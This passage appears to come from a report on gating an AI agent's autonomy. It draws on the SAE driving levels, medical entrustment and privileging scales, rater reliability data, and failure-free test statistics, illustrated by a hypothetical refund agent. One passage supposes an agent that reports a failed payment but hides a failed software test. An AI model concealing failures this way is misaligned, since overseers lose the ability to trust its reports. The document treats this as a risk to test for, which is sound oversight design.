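Some critics argue that J3016 lacks a level between 3 and 4, based on what happens when a Level 3 driver doesn't respond. Let *p* be the chance that the driver takes over in time, *a* the benefit if so, *b* the benefit of the car stopping itself safely, and *c* the harm if nobody is driving. If the car gives a warning and switches off its automation after a fixed time, the expected value is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*. If it keeps control until the driver takes over, and otherwise stops itself safely, the expected value is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The second design is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever drivers sometimes fail to respond.

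The calculation assumes that *p* is the same for both cars. A driver who knows the car will stop itself may respond more slowly, which would reduce the advantage but rarely eliminate it, because a car with nobody in control is so dangerous.

The critics want a separate level for the second design, in which the car expects the driver to respond but can cope if that doesn't happen. SAE International places a feature at Level 4 if it can always reach a safe stop when it needs to, and at Level 3 if it sometimes relies on a person. A Level 3 feature may still be able to stop itself in most situations, but calling it a "partial" Level 4 feature would break the definitions. UN Regulation 157 deals with much of the practical danger by requiring the car to attempt a stop, without adding a level. Similarly, a ladder designer who wants an agent to freeze safely whenever nobody answers can require this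 on every rung where the agent works alone, without adding a separate rung.

Critics also say that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 makes full automation look like the destination and every other level like a stage on the way. SAE International rejects this reading and calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers serve only as names. But SAE's own document slightly weakens this defence, because its list of changes to an earlier German scale includes distinctions that provide for "a step-wise progression through the levels".

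Carmakers haven't moved through the levels in order. Mercedes and BMW both sold Level 3 systems in Germany, but *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German car-trade magazine Autohaus, reported in November 2026 that both were abandoning Level 3 for now. Meanwhile, driver assistance was taking on more tasks, and robotaxis, which have no driver to fall back on, were spreading. The industry is thus expanding below and above Level 3, which depends on an inattentive person becoming attentive.

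Cost, demand or low speed limits could also explain the retreat from Level 3, so the article doesn't show that Level 3 failed because of the takeover problem. But it does show that a middle level needs its own justification. An agent could likewise go from having every action approved to working alone within tight limits, without passing through a level where someone must be ready to take over at short notice.

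### "Level 2++" and drivers' understanding

Mercedes has improved its driver assistance in ways the automation scale has no number for, so *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) reviews MB.Drive Assist Pro as an impressive "Level 2++" system. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) reports that it will handle lane changes, junctions and traffic lights along a whole navigation route, and should reach Germany and the US in the first half of 2027. A separate hands-free system for motorways works at up to 130 km/h and arrives in Germany at the end of 2026.

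SAE International rules out qualified and fractional levels, such as "Level 2+", because they blur who is responsible for what. A driver who has to supervise is at Level 2 whether the car can follow one lane or cross a city. The plus sign correctly indicates that the car can do more in more places, but it also suggests that the driver is partway to Level 3, even though the driver's duty to watch hasn't changed.

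The usual warnings do little to clarify the driver's job. Ashby reports that Mercedes says drivers of the hands-free system "must always be ready to take over", but so must Level 3 users. A Level 3 user can wait for a prompt from the car, whereas a Level 2 driver has to spot the danger without one, and a buyer can't tell from the word "ready" which of the two applies. Auto Innovators (2022), a carmakers' trade association, wrote to SAE International about "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers over the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5, particularly over what the person in the driver's seat is responsible for.

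An MIT AgeLab study, *Towards a human-centric taxonomy of automation types*, surveyed consumers to compare how accurately they interpreted the six SAE levels and a new set of categories written for consumers. The new set had mixed benefits. With both sets, people were best at telling the extremes apart. The study proposes just two categories for the public, "driving" and "riding".

The two categories, driving and riding, are easy to remember, but Level 3 doesn't fit either well. People who think they are riding may fall asleep, and people who think they are driving gain nothing from the car's ability to monitor the road. Mobileye, a supplier to carmakers, uses four categories based on the driver's eyes and hands: eyes on and hands on, eyes on and hands off, eyes off and hands off, and no driver. The first two are both supervised driving and can both fall within Level 2. Drivers can follow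 these labels without understanding the technology, although "eyes off" leaves out the duty to respond to a takeover request.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 classifies driving by legal responsibility. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately. Some self-driving features need a "user-in-charge", who sits in the vehicle and must respond to a transition demand, but who generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. Others need no such person, and a licensed operator is responsible for the journey. Together with ordinary driving, these make three categories that closely match the three jobs in J3016.

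The right number of categories therefore depends on who has to use them. A court needs to know who was responsible, a driver where to look, and an engineer which functions the system performs. A company can also fit the categories for its agents to the people who use them. The engineers who set an agent's permissions may work with six levels, while the employees who check its work see only three instructions, such as "approve each one", "check them all tonight" and "check the sample on Friday".

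### Asking the same questions about the refund agent

The driving levels suggest reviewing an existing autonomy scale by writing down what the person does at each level and marking where that changes.

| Rung | What the employee does | Change in the job | Change in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Decides each refund and pays it | | |
| 2 | Approves each prepared payment | Small: still judges every case first | None |
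| 3 | Checks every payment that evening | Large: the money has already gone | From $0 to $5,000 |
| 4 | Checks every payment that evening | None | 4 times |
| 5 | Checks a sample each week | Large: never sees most payments | 7 times |
| 6 | Audits once a month | Moderate: finds problems much later | 43 times |

The move from rung 3 to rung 4 is like extending a Level 2 system to new roads. The employee's routine stays the same, so the gate can mainly test whether the agent handles larger refunds well. The moves to rungs 3 and 5 are more like the step from Level 2 to Level 3. For those, the shop needs evidence that its employees can do their new job, as well as a good record from the agent. Someone who is good at rejecting a bad refund before payment may be poor at spotting the same refund in a list of 200 at the end of the day.

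The table also shows where the comparison with driving stops being useful. The step to rung 6 changes the employee's job less than the step to rung 3 does, but it adds far more to the possible loss. J3016 can leave such differences to a separate description of the driving conditions, but a ladder needs a gate wherever the possible harm rises sharply, even if nobody's job changes. The shop could still merge rungs 3 and 4 into one named level with an adjustable limit. Employees would have one fewer routine to tell apart, and the agent would still have to pass a gate before the limit rose from $25 to $100.

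## Checking that reviewers can tell the levels apart: lessons from medical training and privileging

A boundary between two levels is of little use if the people who decide on promotions can't tell which level an agent belongs at. Carmakers mostly avoid this problem because they assign a level to a design. Hospitals have to judge individual trainees as they progress from watching to treating patients alone. Over the past two decades, medical educators have written scales of supervision, subdivided their levels, and measured how consistently supervisors use them.

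### One activity at a time

In medical training, entrustment is a decision about how much supervision a trainee needs for a particular activity, such as inserting an intravenous line or assessing a patient with chest pain. The same trainee may insert lines alone and still need a supervisor in the room for a resuscitation. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed the approach in 2005, and many training programmes use his five levels of supervision or a version of them.

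Chen, van den Broek and ten Cate, in *Entrustable Professional Activities In Undergraduate Medical Education*, split the lowest three levels into seven, which makes nine in all. They used the intravenous line as their example:

| Ten Cate's level | Finer level | What happens with an intravenous line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. May not do the activity | 1a. May not watch | The student first needs training in confidentiality and infection control |
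| | 1b. May watch | The student watches the supervisor insert the line |
| 2. Full supervision | 2a. Works together with the supervisor | The student inserts the line while the supervisor points out the vein and hands over equipment |
| | 2b. Supervisor in the room | The student works alone while the supervisor watches, ready to step in |
| 3. Supervision on demand | 3a. Supervisor nearby, checks everything | The supervisor waits outside, then checks the line thoroughly before use |
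| | 3b. Supervisor nearby, checks key findings | The supervisor takes a quick look |
| | 3c. Supervisor at a distance | The supervisor checks the line only if the student reports a problem |
| 4. No supervision | 4 | The student inserts the line and starts using it without contacting anyone |
| 5. Supervises others | 5 | The student supervises junior students |

Medical students rarely practise unsupervised, so for most activities they could expect only two promotions on the five-level scale, from level 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The scale would hardly reflect years of improvement. The finer levels mark changes that a supervisor can see, such as who is in the room and how much of the finished work somebody checks. Chen, van den Broek and ten Cate considered a separate scale for students but preferred to keep the five main levels, so that medical schools and hospitals could share one scale.

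Other groups have adapted the levels to their own trainees. Tu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, use eight for radiographers in Taiwan, because they split levels 2 and 3 but not level 1. Kwan, Crampton and colleagues (2016), in *Bridging the gap*, worked with 12 emergency doctors in Sydney who supervise doctors in their first year after medical school, and settled on three levels, from close supervision to minimal supervision. US paediatric programmes record eight sub-levels, but Kakara Anderson, West and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States*, used those records to study when residents (doctors training in a specialty) reached the main levels 3, 4 and 5, where supervision changes significantly.

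The refund agent could likewise spend months on rung 2, where an employee approves every payment. The shop could split that rung so that the employee at first recalculates each refund from the order record and later checks only the amount and the reason, similar to the step from 3a to 3b. The later check would save time, and the employee would still approve every payment.

Splitting a scale into finer levels makes its numbers harder to compare with those on other scales. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* describes a five-level adaptation of the finer scale. Level 5 on this adaptation means working unsupervised, which is level 4 on ten Cate's scale. A company that accepts another company's rating of an agent therefore needs the wording of the level as well as its number.

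All these scales describe levels by what the supervisor does. Older scales used adjectives, such as "poor" to "excellent", which left each supervisor to decide what counted as excellent. Dudek, Gofton and colleagues found that doctors and residents considered the supervision wording concrete and defensible, and felt able to use the whole scale. They also noticed that a supervision level doesn't show how a trainee compares with others at the same stage.

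The evidence that this wording makes ratings more consistent is weaker. *Do entrustment scales make a difference in the inter-rater reliability* (Eltayar, Aref and colleagues, 2022) studied one orthopaedic department in Egypt. Consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha (where 1 is perfect), was between 0.68 and 0.81 for supervision levels, 0.54 for descriptions of performance, and 0.27 for personal judgement with no written criteria. But the supervisors used the supervision levels for practical work and the other two methods for case discussions, so the difference in tasks could explain much of the gap.

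### The help a trainee got and the help to plan for

A supervisor who rates a trainee may be recording how much help the trainee got today, or deciding how much to give from now on. In *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* (2020), van Enk and ten Cate explain why the two tasks need different scales.

The surgical Ottawa scale records how much help a trainee got, from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". Each rating describes a single operation, and the reason for it may have little to do with the trainee's skill. The supervising surgeon may have taken over because the operating theatre was running late, or may not have been needed because the night was quiet.

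A forward-looking decision gives permission for cases that nobody has seen yet. In the Netherlands, a committee can allow a resident to carry out an activity from then on with a stated amount of supervision. It considers earlier ratings, test results and its members' experience of working with the resident. In one Dutch paediatric programme, all the supervisors fill in a form before the meeting and then discuss their differences until they agree. The forms record what each supervisor thought before hearing the others.

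Supervisors seem to find it easier to report what they did. *Entrustable professional activities as a training and assessment framework* describes a pilot in which US medical schools tried both kinds of scale. Most of the schools settled on the one that records help given, because assessors preferred it. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, chose a forward-looking question for trainee occupational therapists. They expected a heavy workload or a difficult patient to affect the rating less that way.

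A company can use both. The refund agent's log may show that employees corrected 4 of last month's 1,000 draft payments, which records how much help the agent received. Letting the agent pay $25 without approval is a decision about future claims that nobody will read first, so the gate needs a person's judgement as well as the correction rate.

The medical forms also let reviewers decline to give a rating. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors first had to state whether they had directly observed the student and whether they felt comfortable making an entrustment decision. They could also choose "unable to evaluate" for any activity. Without that option, a reviewer who has hardly seen the agent's work still gives a rating, which looks the same as everyone else's.

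### Privileging: many short ladders

A fully trained surgeon is at level 4 or 5 in her specialty, but a hospital that hires her still decides which procedures she may perform there. Hospitals call this privileging. If she has removed gallbladders for years and now wants to operate with a surgical robot, she usually has to apply for a new privilege. Often a colleague observes her first few cases and reports on them before the hospital lets her continue alone. The hospital reviews her privileges periodically and can withdraw one while she keeps the rest.

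Each privilege has about three levels: not allowed, allowed with an observer, and allowed alone. The observer only has to judge whether the surgeon can do this procedure safely, not choose among nine levels or sum up her ability in one number. Chen, van den Broek and ten Cate mention that the University Medical Center Utrecht introduced privileges for medical students, covering tasks such as ordering routine laboratory tests and placing urinary catheters. They also mention a proposal to store each student's permissions on a digital badge, which a nurse could check before handing over a task. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals follows a similar pattern, with doctors reviewing a first batch for each class of drug.

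The refund agent could hold separate privileges for late parcels, duplicate charges and damaged goods. Reviewers would find each decision easier, but each privilege would need its own evidence, as any separate ladder would.

A few observed cases are weaker evidence for an agent than for a surgeon. A surgeon who makes a serious mistake in one case out of ten has a 59% chance of getting through five observed cases without one (0.9 to the fifth power). Hospitals can accept such a short test because they also have her years of training, her examinations and her record elsewhere. A newly built agent has nothing comparable, so reviewers have to rely much more on its observed cases.

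According to van Enk and ten Cate, Dutch departments and hospitals don't always recognise the permissions, or entrustments, that a trainee doctor earned elsewhere. This frustrates trainees, but the caution is reasonable if the new hospital has different equipment or sicker patients.

### How far one rating can be trusted

A rating depends on the supervisor and the case as well as on the trainee. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, measured how much each contributes. They analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 ear, nose and throat residents in Taiwan. The 448 supervisors used a five-level scale much like ten Cate's to rate 11 activities in five settings, such as the ward and the operating room.

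Differences between residents accounted for only 26.9% of the variation in ratings. Another 10.8% came from some supervisors being stricter than others, and 10.4% from supervisors rating particular residents higher or lower than other supervisors did. The largest share, 40.1%, came from the individual encounter and whatever else the model couldn't explain. The rest came from the activity, the setting, and combinations of these with residents and supervisors.

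Averaging over many ratings reduces the noise. Absolute dependability is the share of the variation in residents' averages that comes from the residents themselves, so a value of 1 would mean that supervisors, cases and settings made no difference. The standard error of measurement gives the remaining noise in levels, as the typical distance between a resident's average and the average the same resident would get from unlimited ratings by every kind of supervisor in every setting.

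| Ratings | Supervisors | Activities | Settings | Absolute dependability | Standard error, in levels | Placed on the wrong level | Placed wrongly if each level were split in two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 59% | 79% |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 23% | 55% |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 12% | 43% |
| 30 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 7% | 37% |
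| 87 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 2% | 23% |

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues projected the dependability and standard errors for 10 or more ratings. The top row and the last two columns follow from their figures, assuming errors follow a bell curve and the resident's true level is exactly in the middle of a band. That is the easiest case to classify. A resident on the boundary between two levels would be placed in each about half the time, however many ratings there were.

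A single rating is nearly useless for placing a resident because its standard error is almost as wide as a whole level. With 30 well-spread ratings, the error falls to just over a quarter of a level, and the five-level scale works fairly well. Splitting every level in two would undo much of that gain. Even with 87 ratings, the median number per resident, placement would be about as unreliable as it is with 10 ratings on the original scale. This assumes that the split doesn't change the noise in the ratings, though clearer wording for the new levels could reduce it.

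### Why more ratings from the same person don't help much

The number of supervisors matters as well as the number of ratings. Differences between supervisors contribute a variance of 0.25, of which 0.13 comes from their general strictness and 0.12 from their views of particular residents. Averaging divides this variance by the number of supervisors, so with one supervisor it stays at 0.25 however many ratings that supervisor gives. Because the standard error is the square root of the total variance, one supervisor's ratings can never bring it below half a level. Thirty ratings from one supervisor, spread over six activities and four settings, would have a standard error of about 0.54, which is worse than ten ratings from three supervisors.

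In practice, residents' ratings are less spread out than their number suggests. Of the Taiwanese residents, 88.4% had at least 30 ratings, but only 70.8% also had the six supervisors, six activities and four settings that the projection assumes. For the median resident, about half the ratings came from a single setting.

A shop could easily make this mistake with the refund agent. If one employee approves 3,000 payments, the record is large, but it depends on what that employee counts as a wrong refund. Having a second and third employee check a few hundred of those payments would probably improve the record more than another 3,000 approvals by the first.

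Supervisors also rated residents 0.34 of a level lower on advanced cases than on routine ones. This difference is larger than the standard error with 20 ratings, so a resident who saw only routine patients could look noticeably more ready than an equally good colleague who saw difficult ones. Similarly, an agent's record should show how many of its tasks were hard, especially if employees had been keeping the awkward cases for themselves.

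Chen, Hsieh and colleagues warn against using these numbers as a standard for promotion. Their averages combine all 11 activities, so 30 ratings don't show that a resident is ready to do any particular activity alone. They also treated the levels as evenly spaced numbers, although the step from watching to doing may be much larger than the step from working independently to supervising others.

Studies elsewhere have been less encouraging. *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions* (2024) examines ratings of medical students at several institutions and concludes that such ratings are not consistently reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. It also suggests that reliability may depend less on the choice of scale or on supervisor training than educators had thought.

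One possible reason is that the Taiwanese residents differed more from each other. Dependability falls when candidates are more alike, even if the ratings are just as precise. If the variance between residents were half as large, dependability with 30 ratings would drop from 0.80 to about 0.67, while the standard error would stay at 0.28. The standard error is therefore more useful for a ladder, because the purpose of a gate is to establish whether one agent is good enough, regardless of how much it differs from others.

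Neither figure reveals a bias that reviewers share. Kakara Anderson and colleagues found differences between demographic groups in how soon US paediatric residents reached the highest supervision level, but not in how soon they reached levels 3 and 4. Such differences can reflect biased assessment or unequal opportunities to learn, and more ratings from the same system would not remove them. Reviewers of an AI agent could share a different bias. If they all trust fluent explanations, for example, they may agree on a wrong rating.

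### Nine points or three

Anaesthetists in Australia and New Zealand use an unusually fine scale of nine points. At points 1 to 3 the trainee needs the supervisor in the theatre suite, at 4 to 6 the supervisor can be elsewhere in the hospital, and at 7 to 9 the supervisor need not be on site. At point 2 the supervisor would leave the trainee alone for a brief coffee break, and at point 3 for long enough to eat lunch.

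Castanelli, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, asked 113 pairs of trainees and supervisors to rate the same case separately on a nine-point scale. The trainee and supervisor chose the same point in 32% of cases and were within one point of each other in 66%. Agreement was 0.67 on the intraclass correlation coefficient, where 1 means identical ratings. When the researchers merged the nine points into the three groups, agreement was 0.58.

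A coarser scale didn't improve agreement. Whether merging scores helps depends on where the disagreements fall. Merging hides the difference between a 7 and a 9, but it puts a 6 and a 7 in different categories and discards the information that they are close.

The results don't show that nine points are better than three. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.49 to 0.79 for nine points and 0.45 to 0.69 for three, mostly overlap, and Castanelli and colleagues report no test of the difference. They also compared trainees with their supervisors. Two supervisors watching the same case might agree more closely because they have similar experience.

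The largest disagreements had little to do with the number of levels on the scale. One trainee gave an eye-block anaesthetic that went smoothly and chose a self-rating of 7. The supervisor called the block excellent but gave a 3, apparently because the trainee had little experience of adapting when things go wrong. In another case, a supervisor guided a trainee through an unfamiliar way of giving a spinal anaesthetic. The trainee considered this help crucial and chose 2, while the supervisor thought it minor and chose 7. Both pairs of ratings would still be at opposite ends of a three-level scale.

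Castanelli and colleagues suggest that the wording of the form may partly explain the disagreement. The question is what level of supervision the trainee requires for "THIS case overall", which could mean the help needed during the case or the help needed next time. A company whose reviewers disagree widely should check whether they are interpreting the question the same way before it merges any levels.

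The trainees who needed the most supervision were the most likely to underestimate how much they needed. Among those whom supervisors rated from 1 to 6, 26% rated themselves higher than their supervisor did, compared with 8% of those rated from 7 to 9. This is a reason to be cautious about levels at which an agent decides for itself when to ask for help. AI agents may not show the same pattern, but a shop can check by counting the cases in which an agent should have asked for help and did not.

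### When another level adds information

An extra level is informative if reviewers can see a difference between candidates on either side of it and have enough evidence to measure it. A split between "fairly reliable" and "reliable" doesn't meet the first condition, but the split between 2a and 2b does, because anyone in the room can see whether the supervisor is still helping.

The standard error gives a rough test of the second condition. To correctly place 90% of candidates whose true position is the middle of a level, the level has to be about 3.3 times as wide as the standard error. With 30 well-spread ratings in the Taiwanese system, that width is 0.92 of a current level, so the existing scale is about as fine as the evidence allows. Levels half as wide as the current ones would need a standard error of about 0.15. By the same calculation, even ratings that covered all 11 activities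 and all five settings would have to number roughly 110 and come from 40 different supervisors, while the median resident had nine.

An entrustment level is not quite the same as a rung on an autonomy ladder. Software enforces the refund agent's limit, so nobody will dispute whether it may pay $25 or $100. Reviewers can disagree only about which limit the agent is ready for. If the shop added a rung at $50, reviewers would probably have no evidence that could show that an agent is ready for $50 but not for $100.

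The $50 rung could still limit losses while the agent built up a record of larger payments, but the shop should say openly that this is the rung's purpose. It could set a fixed number of payments and a loss limit for that rung, and save its reviewers' time for the gates where their judgement can make a difference.

### Where agents differ from trainees

Small early steps are useful in medical training partly because they help students learn. A student who inserts a line with a supervisor watching gets better at it, and growing responsibility is motivating. An agent whose model stays the same may learn nothing from a month on rung 2. The month is useful only because people learn about the agent, so a rung that produces no new evidence and prevents no harm is unnecessary.

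Running identical copies of an agent produces evidence faster but also multiplies the harm from any flaw. If a payment company runs identical agents for 500 shops, each with 200 refunds a day, it can collect 100,000 results in a day. A flaw that spoils one refund in 100 would also cause 1,000 mistakes a day, all of the same kind. A company that promotes every copy at once exposes all its shops to the same flaw, whereas a hospital that entrusts one resident too early puts only that resident's patients at risk, and the next resident will probably have different weaknesses.

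An agent can also change overnight, when its supplier replaces the model. Fu and colleagues include an expiry date in their description of an entrusted activity, which makes sense for skills that fade gradually. A date alone is a poor safeguard for software, because the agent may change long before that date or still be the same when it arrives.

Supervisors also rely on a trainee's character. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, a guide to training medical physicists, lists honest reporting, owning up to mistakes and knowing when to seek help among the qualities that make a trainee trustworthy. A supervisor learns whether a trainee has these qualities by working with them, and can assume that they carry over from one task to the next. That assumption is much less safe for an agent, which may reliably report a failed payment but hide a failed software test. A company therefore has to check honesty separately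 for each kind of task, for example by planting an error and seeing whether the agent reports it.

Ten Cate's level 5, supervising juniors, doesn't carry over well to agents either. A doctor who can work alone may be ready to supervise, but an agent may miss the mistakes of other agents built on the same model. Reviewing other agents' work is better treated as a separate activity with its own levels than as the top level of this scale.

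Companies can measure disagreement between reviewers more easily than hospitals can, because an agent's work leaves a log that any number of people can read. In the Taiwanese data, no two supervisors rated the same encounter, so Chen, Hsieh and colleagues couldn't directly measure how often supervisors would have disagreed. Before using a new ladder, the shop could give three employees the same 50 records, ask each separately which rung the agent is ready for, and count the disagreements at each boundary. That would take a day or two and show which boundaries need clearer wording before any agent reaches them.

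## Calculating how much evidence one promotion needs

Reviewers have to decide how long a track record an agent needs for promotion. The length depends mostly on the tolerated failure rate, which is the highest share of failed tasks acceptable at the next rung. The simplest gate is a failure-free run, a set number of consecutive tasks with none of the failures reviewers are counting.

### The failure-free test

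Suppose the shop can tolerate one wrong refund in 100 on the next rung. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong has a 98% chance of getting two right in a row (0.99 × 0.99), a 37% chance of getting 100 right and just under a 5% chance of getting 299 right. If the shop promotes only agents that handle 299 refunds without a mistake, an agent at the 1% limit will pass about one time in 20, and a worse agent less often.

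The same reasoning works for any tolerated failure rate *p*. An agent that fails at exactly that rate completes *n* tasks without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A false promotion is the promotion of an agent whose true failure rate is above *p*, and the company chooses α, the highest chance it will accept of such an agent passing. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to α and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

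rounded up to a whole task. The confidence level is 1 − α, so an α of 5% corresponds to 95% confidence.

| Tolerated failure rate | Clean tasks for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% | Time for 95%, at 200 tasks a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | A few hours |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 1.5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 15 days |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 150 days |

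Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tasks, while dividing the allowed failure rate by ten takes about ten times as many. At 20 changes a month to payment code, the coding agent would need 15 months to complete even 299 of them.

The formula can also be solved for the failure rate. A run of *n* tasks without a failure rules out, at 95% confidence, failure rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for long runs. Twelve tasks without a failure rule out only rates above about 22%. An agent that fails one task in ten would complete twelve in a row without a failure 28% of the time.

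A 95% confidence level describes how hard the test is for a bad system to pass, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It isn't the chance that a promoted agent is good enough, which also depends on how many of the tested agents are bad. If a company tests 95 agents that fail slightly more often than the 1% allowed and five that never fail, nearly five of the bad agents will pass on average, along with the five good ones, and almost half of the promotions will be false.

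The tolerated failure rate should depend on how much harm a failure can do. Suppose the shop handles 200 refunds a day and can accept $50 a day in wrong refunds. If every wrong refund is as large as the limit allows, the shop can tolerate a 1% failure rate with a $25 limit, but only 0.025% with a $1,000 limit. Showing the lower rate takes 11,982 refunds without a failure, or 60 days, compared with a day and a half for the 1% rate.

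### What one failure does to the number

One wrong refund in 299 doesn't prove that an agent's failure rate is above the 1% limit, since even an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. But the shop can now rule out only failure rates above about 1.6%.

A gate that allows one failure needs a longer test. The chance that an agent at the limit has no failures or exactly one must be at most α:

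(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

At 95% confidence, this takes 473 tasks for a 1% limit and 4,742 instead of 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. The table shows what happens at the 1% limit as the shop allows more failures.

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.1% | With a true rate of 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
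| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

An agent at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing any one of the four tests, but the longer tests reject fewer good agents. The failure-free test rejects a quarter of agents that are ten times better than they need to be, so it suits work where tasks are slow or expensive and a false rejection does little harm. The shop has to choose a row before the test starts, because adding tasks after a failure gives a bad agent another chance to pass.

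### When a clean record misleads

The formula assumes that every task has the same chance of failure and that one result doesn't affect the next. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumptions about miles driven by a self-driving car and consider them an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. But they note that cars receive updates during testing and move to new environments, either of which can change the failure rate. Likewise, if the supplier replaces the refund agent's model after 200 clean refunds, the next 99 come from a different agent and can't be added to the first 200 to reach 299.

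Similar tasks can also make a record seem like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose 300 refund claims come from 30 failed deliveries, each of which affected ten customers, and the agent always treats the ten claims from one delivery alike. The shop has seen only 30 separate decisions. If all were right, the shop can rule out failure rates above about 9.5%, rather than the 1% it could rule out with 300 independent claims.

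A test can also contain the wrong mixture of work. Suppose the refund agent never makes a mistake with late parcels but gets 10% of damaged-goods claims wrong. Employees keep most damaged-goods claims for themselves, so the agent handles only six among its 299 test claims. It has a 53% chance of passing without a mistake. After promotion, damaged goods make up a fifth of its claims, and it gets 2% of all refunds wrong, twice the limit. A test with the real mixture would have included about 60 damaged-goods claims, and the agent would have had a 0.2% chance of passing.

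Finally, reviewers have to notice the failures. If employees catch only half of the wrong refunds, an agent with a 1% failure rate appears to have a rate of 0.5%, and the shop needs 598 apparently clean refunds instead of 299. The shop could measure how many the employees miss by using the planted checks that Weber and Taneja recommend.

### California's test miles

California has three stages for self-driving vehicles. Under rules approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies for commercial deployment. In each testing phase, it must complete 50,000 miles with light vehicles or 500,000 with heavy ones (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

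If a light vehicle completes 50,000 miles without a crash, that rules out only crash rates above about one per 16,700 miles. Human drivers in the US have about one police-recorded crash per 530,000 miles (around six million crashes a year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles). A vehicle that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without a crash. Showing that it crashes no more often than people do would take about 1.6 million crash-free miles. The comparison is rough, because people don't report many minor crashes to the police.

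The mileage also isn't directly comparable between the two phases, because in the first a safety driver can brake in time to prevent a crash that would otherwise have counted against the vehicle. A fleet of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, could finish either phase in ten days without encountering snow or a change of season.

The mileage is therefore useful mainly for ruling out very poor systems. The rest of the argument has to come from the safety case, a document that explains, with evidence, how the vehicle and its driving system operate. According to the law firm Covington, it must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV evaluates its substance, with outside technical help if necessary. A safety case can cover matters that a crash count over 50,000 miles would not reveal, such as how the vehicle responds when a sensor fails.

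The rules don't set a maximum failure rate. The DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" before it allows deployment, but Covington points out that the rules don't define this phrase. Two officials could read the same safety case and demand different amounts of evidence.

According to Covington, California requires a manufacturer to have its permit modified if it makes any of seven kinds of change to a vehicle or its operation, including a new automation level or different days of operation. A modification brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose for AI agents would work similarly.

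### Utah's 250 renewals

Utah's ladder for prescription renewals counts cases instead of miles. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that asks patients about their medicines and health and decides whether to renew a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms the parties signed in October 2025. In phase one, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. In phase two, they review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. In phase three, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

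When the pilot launched, Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The signed agreement didn't require this, but the state has since adopted a similar rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the original threshold was 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately after its own 250 prescriptions. Each advance still needs the office's approval.

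With no errors, 250 renewals rule out failure rates above about 1.2%. Under the original rule, that limit would have applied only to the average across all medicines. If blood thinners had made up 4% of requests, the 250 would have included ten of them, and ten renewals without an error rule out only failure rates above 26%. The new rule fixes this but slows the pilot, because with ten groups, Doctronic would need 2,500 reviewed renewals before every group could advance.

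If every disagreement counts as an error, the early results included some errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. If the remaining 3% were failures, 250 renewals would contain about eight, and the state could rule out only failure rates of nearly 6% or more.

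But disagreement between a physician and the AI is a poor measure of failure. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent physicians disagree in several cases out of 100, even a perfect AI would disagree with a physician too often to show a failure rate below 1%. Counting harmful errors separately makes more sense. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

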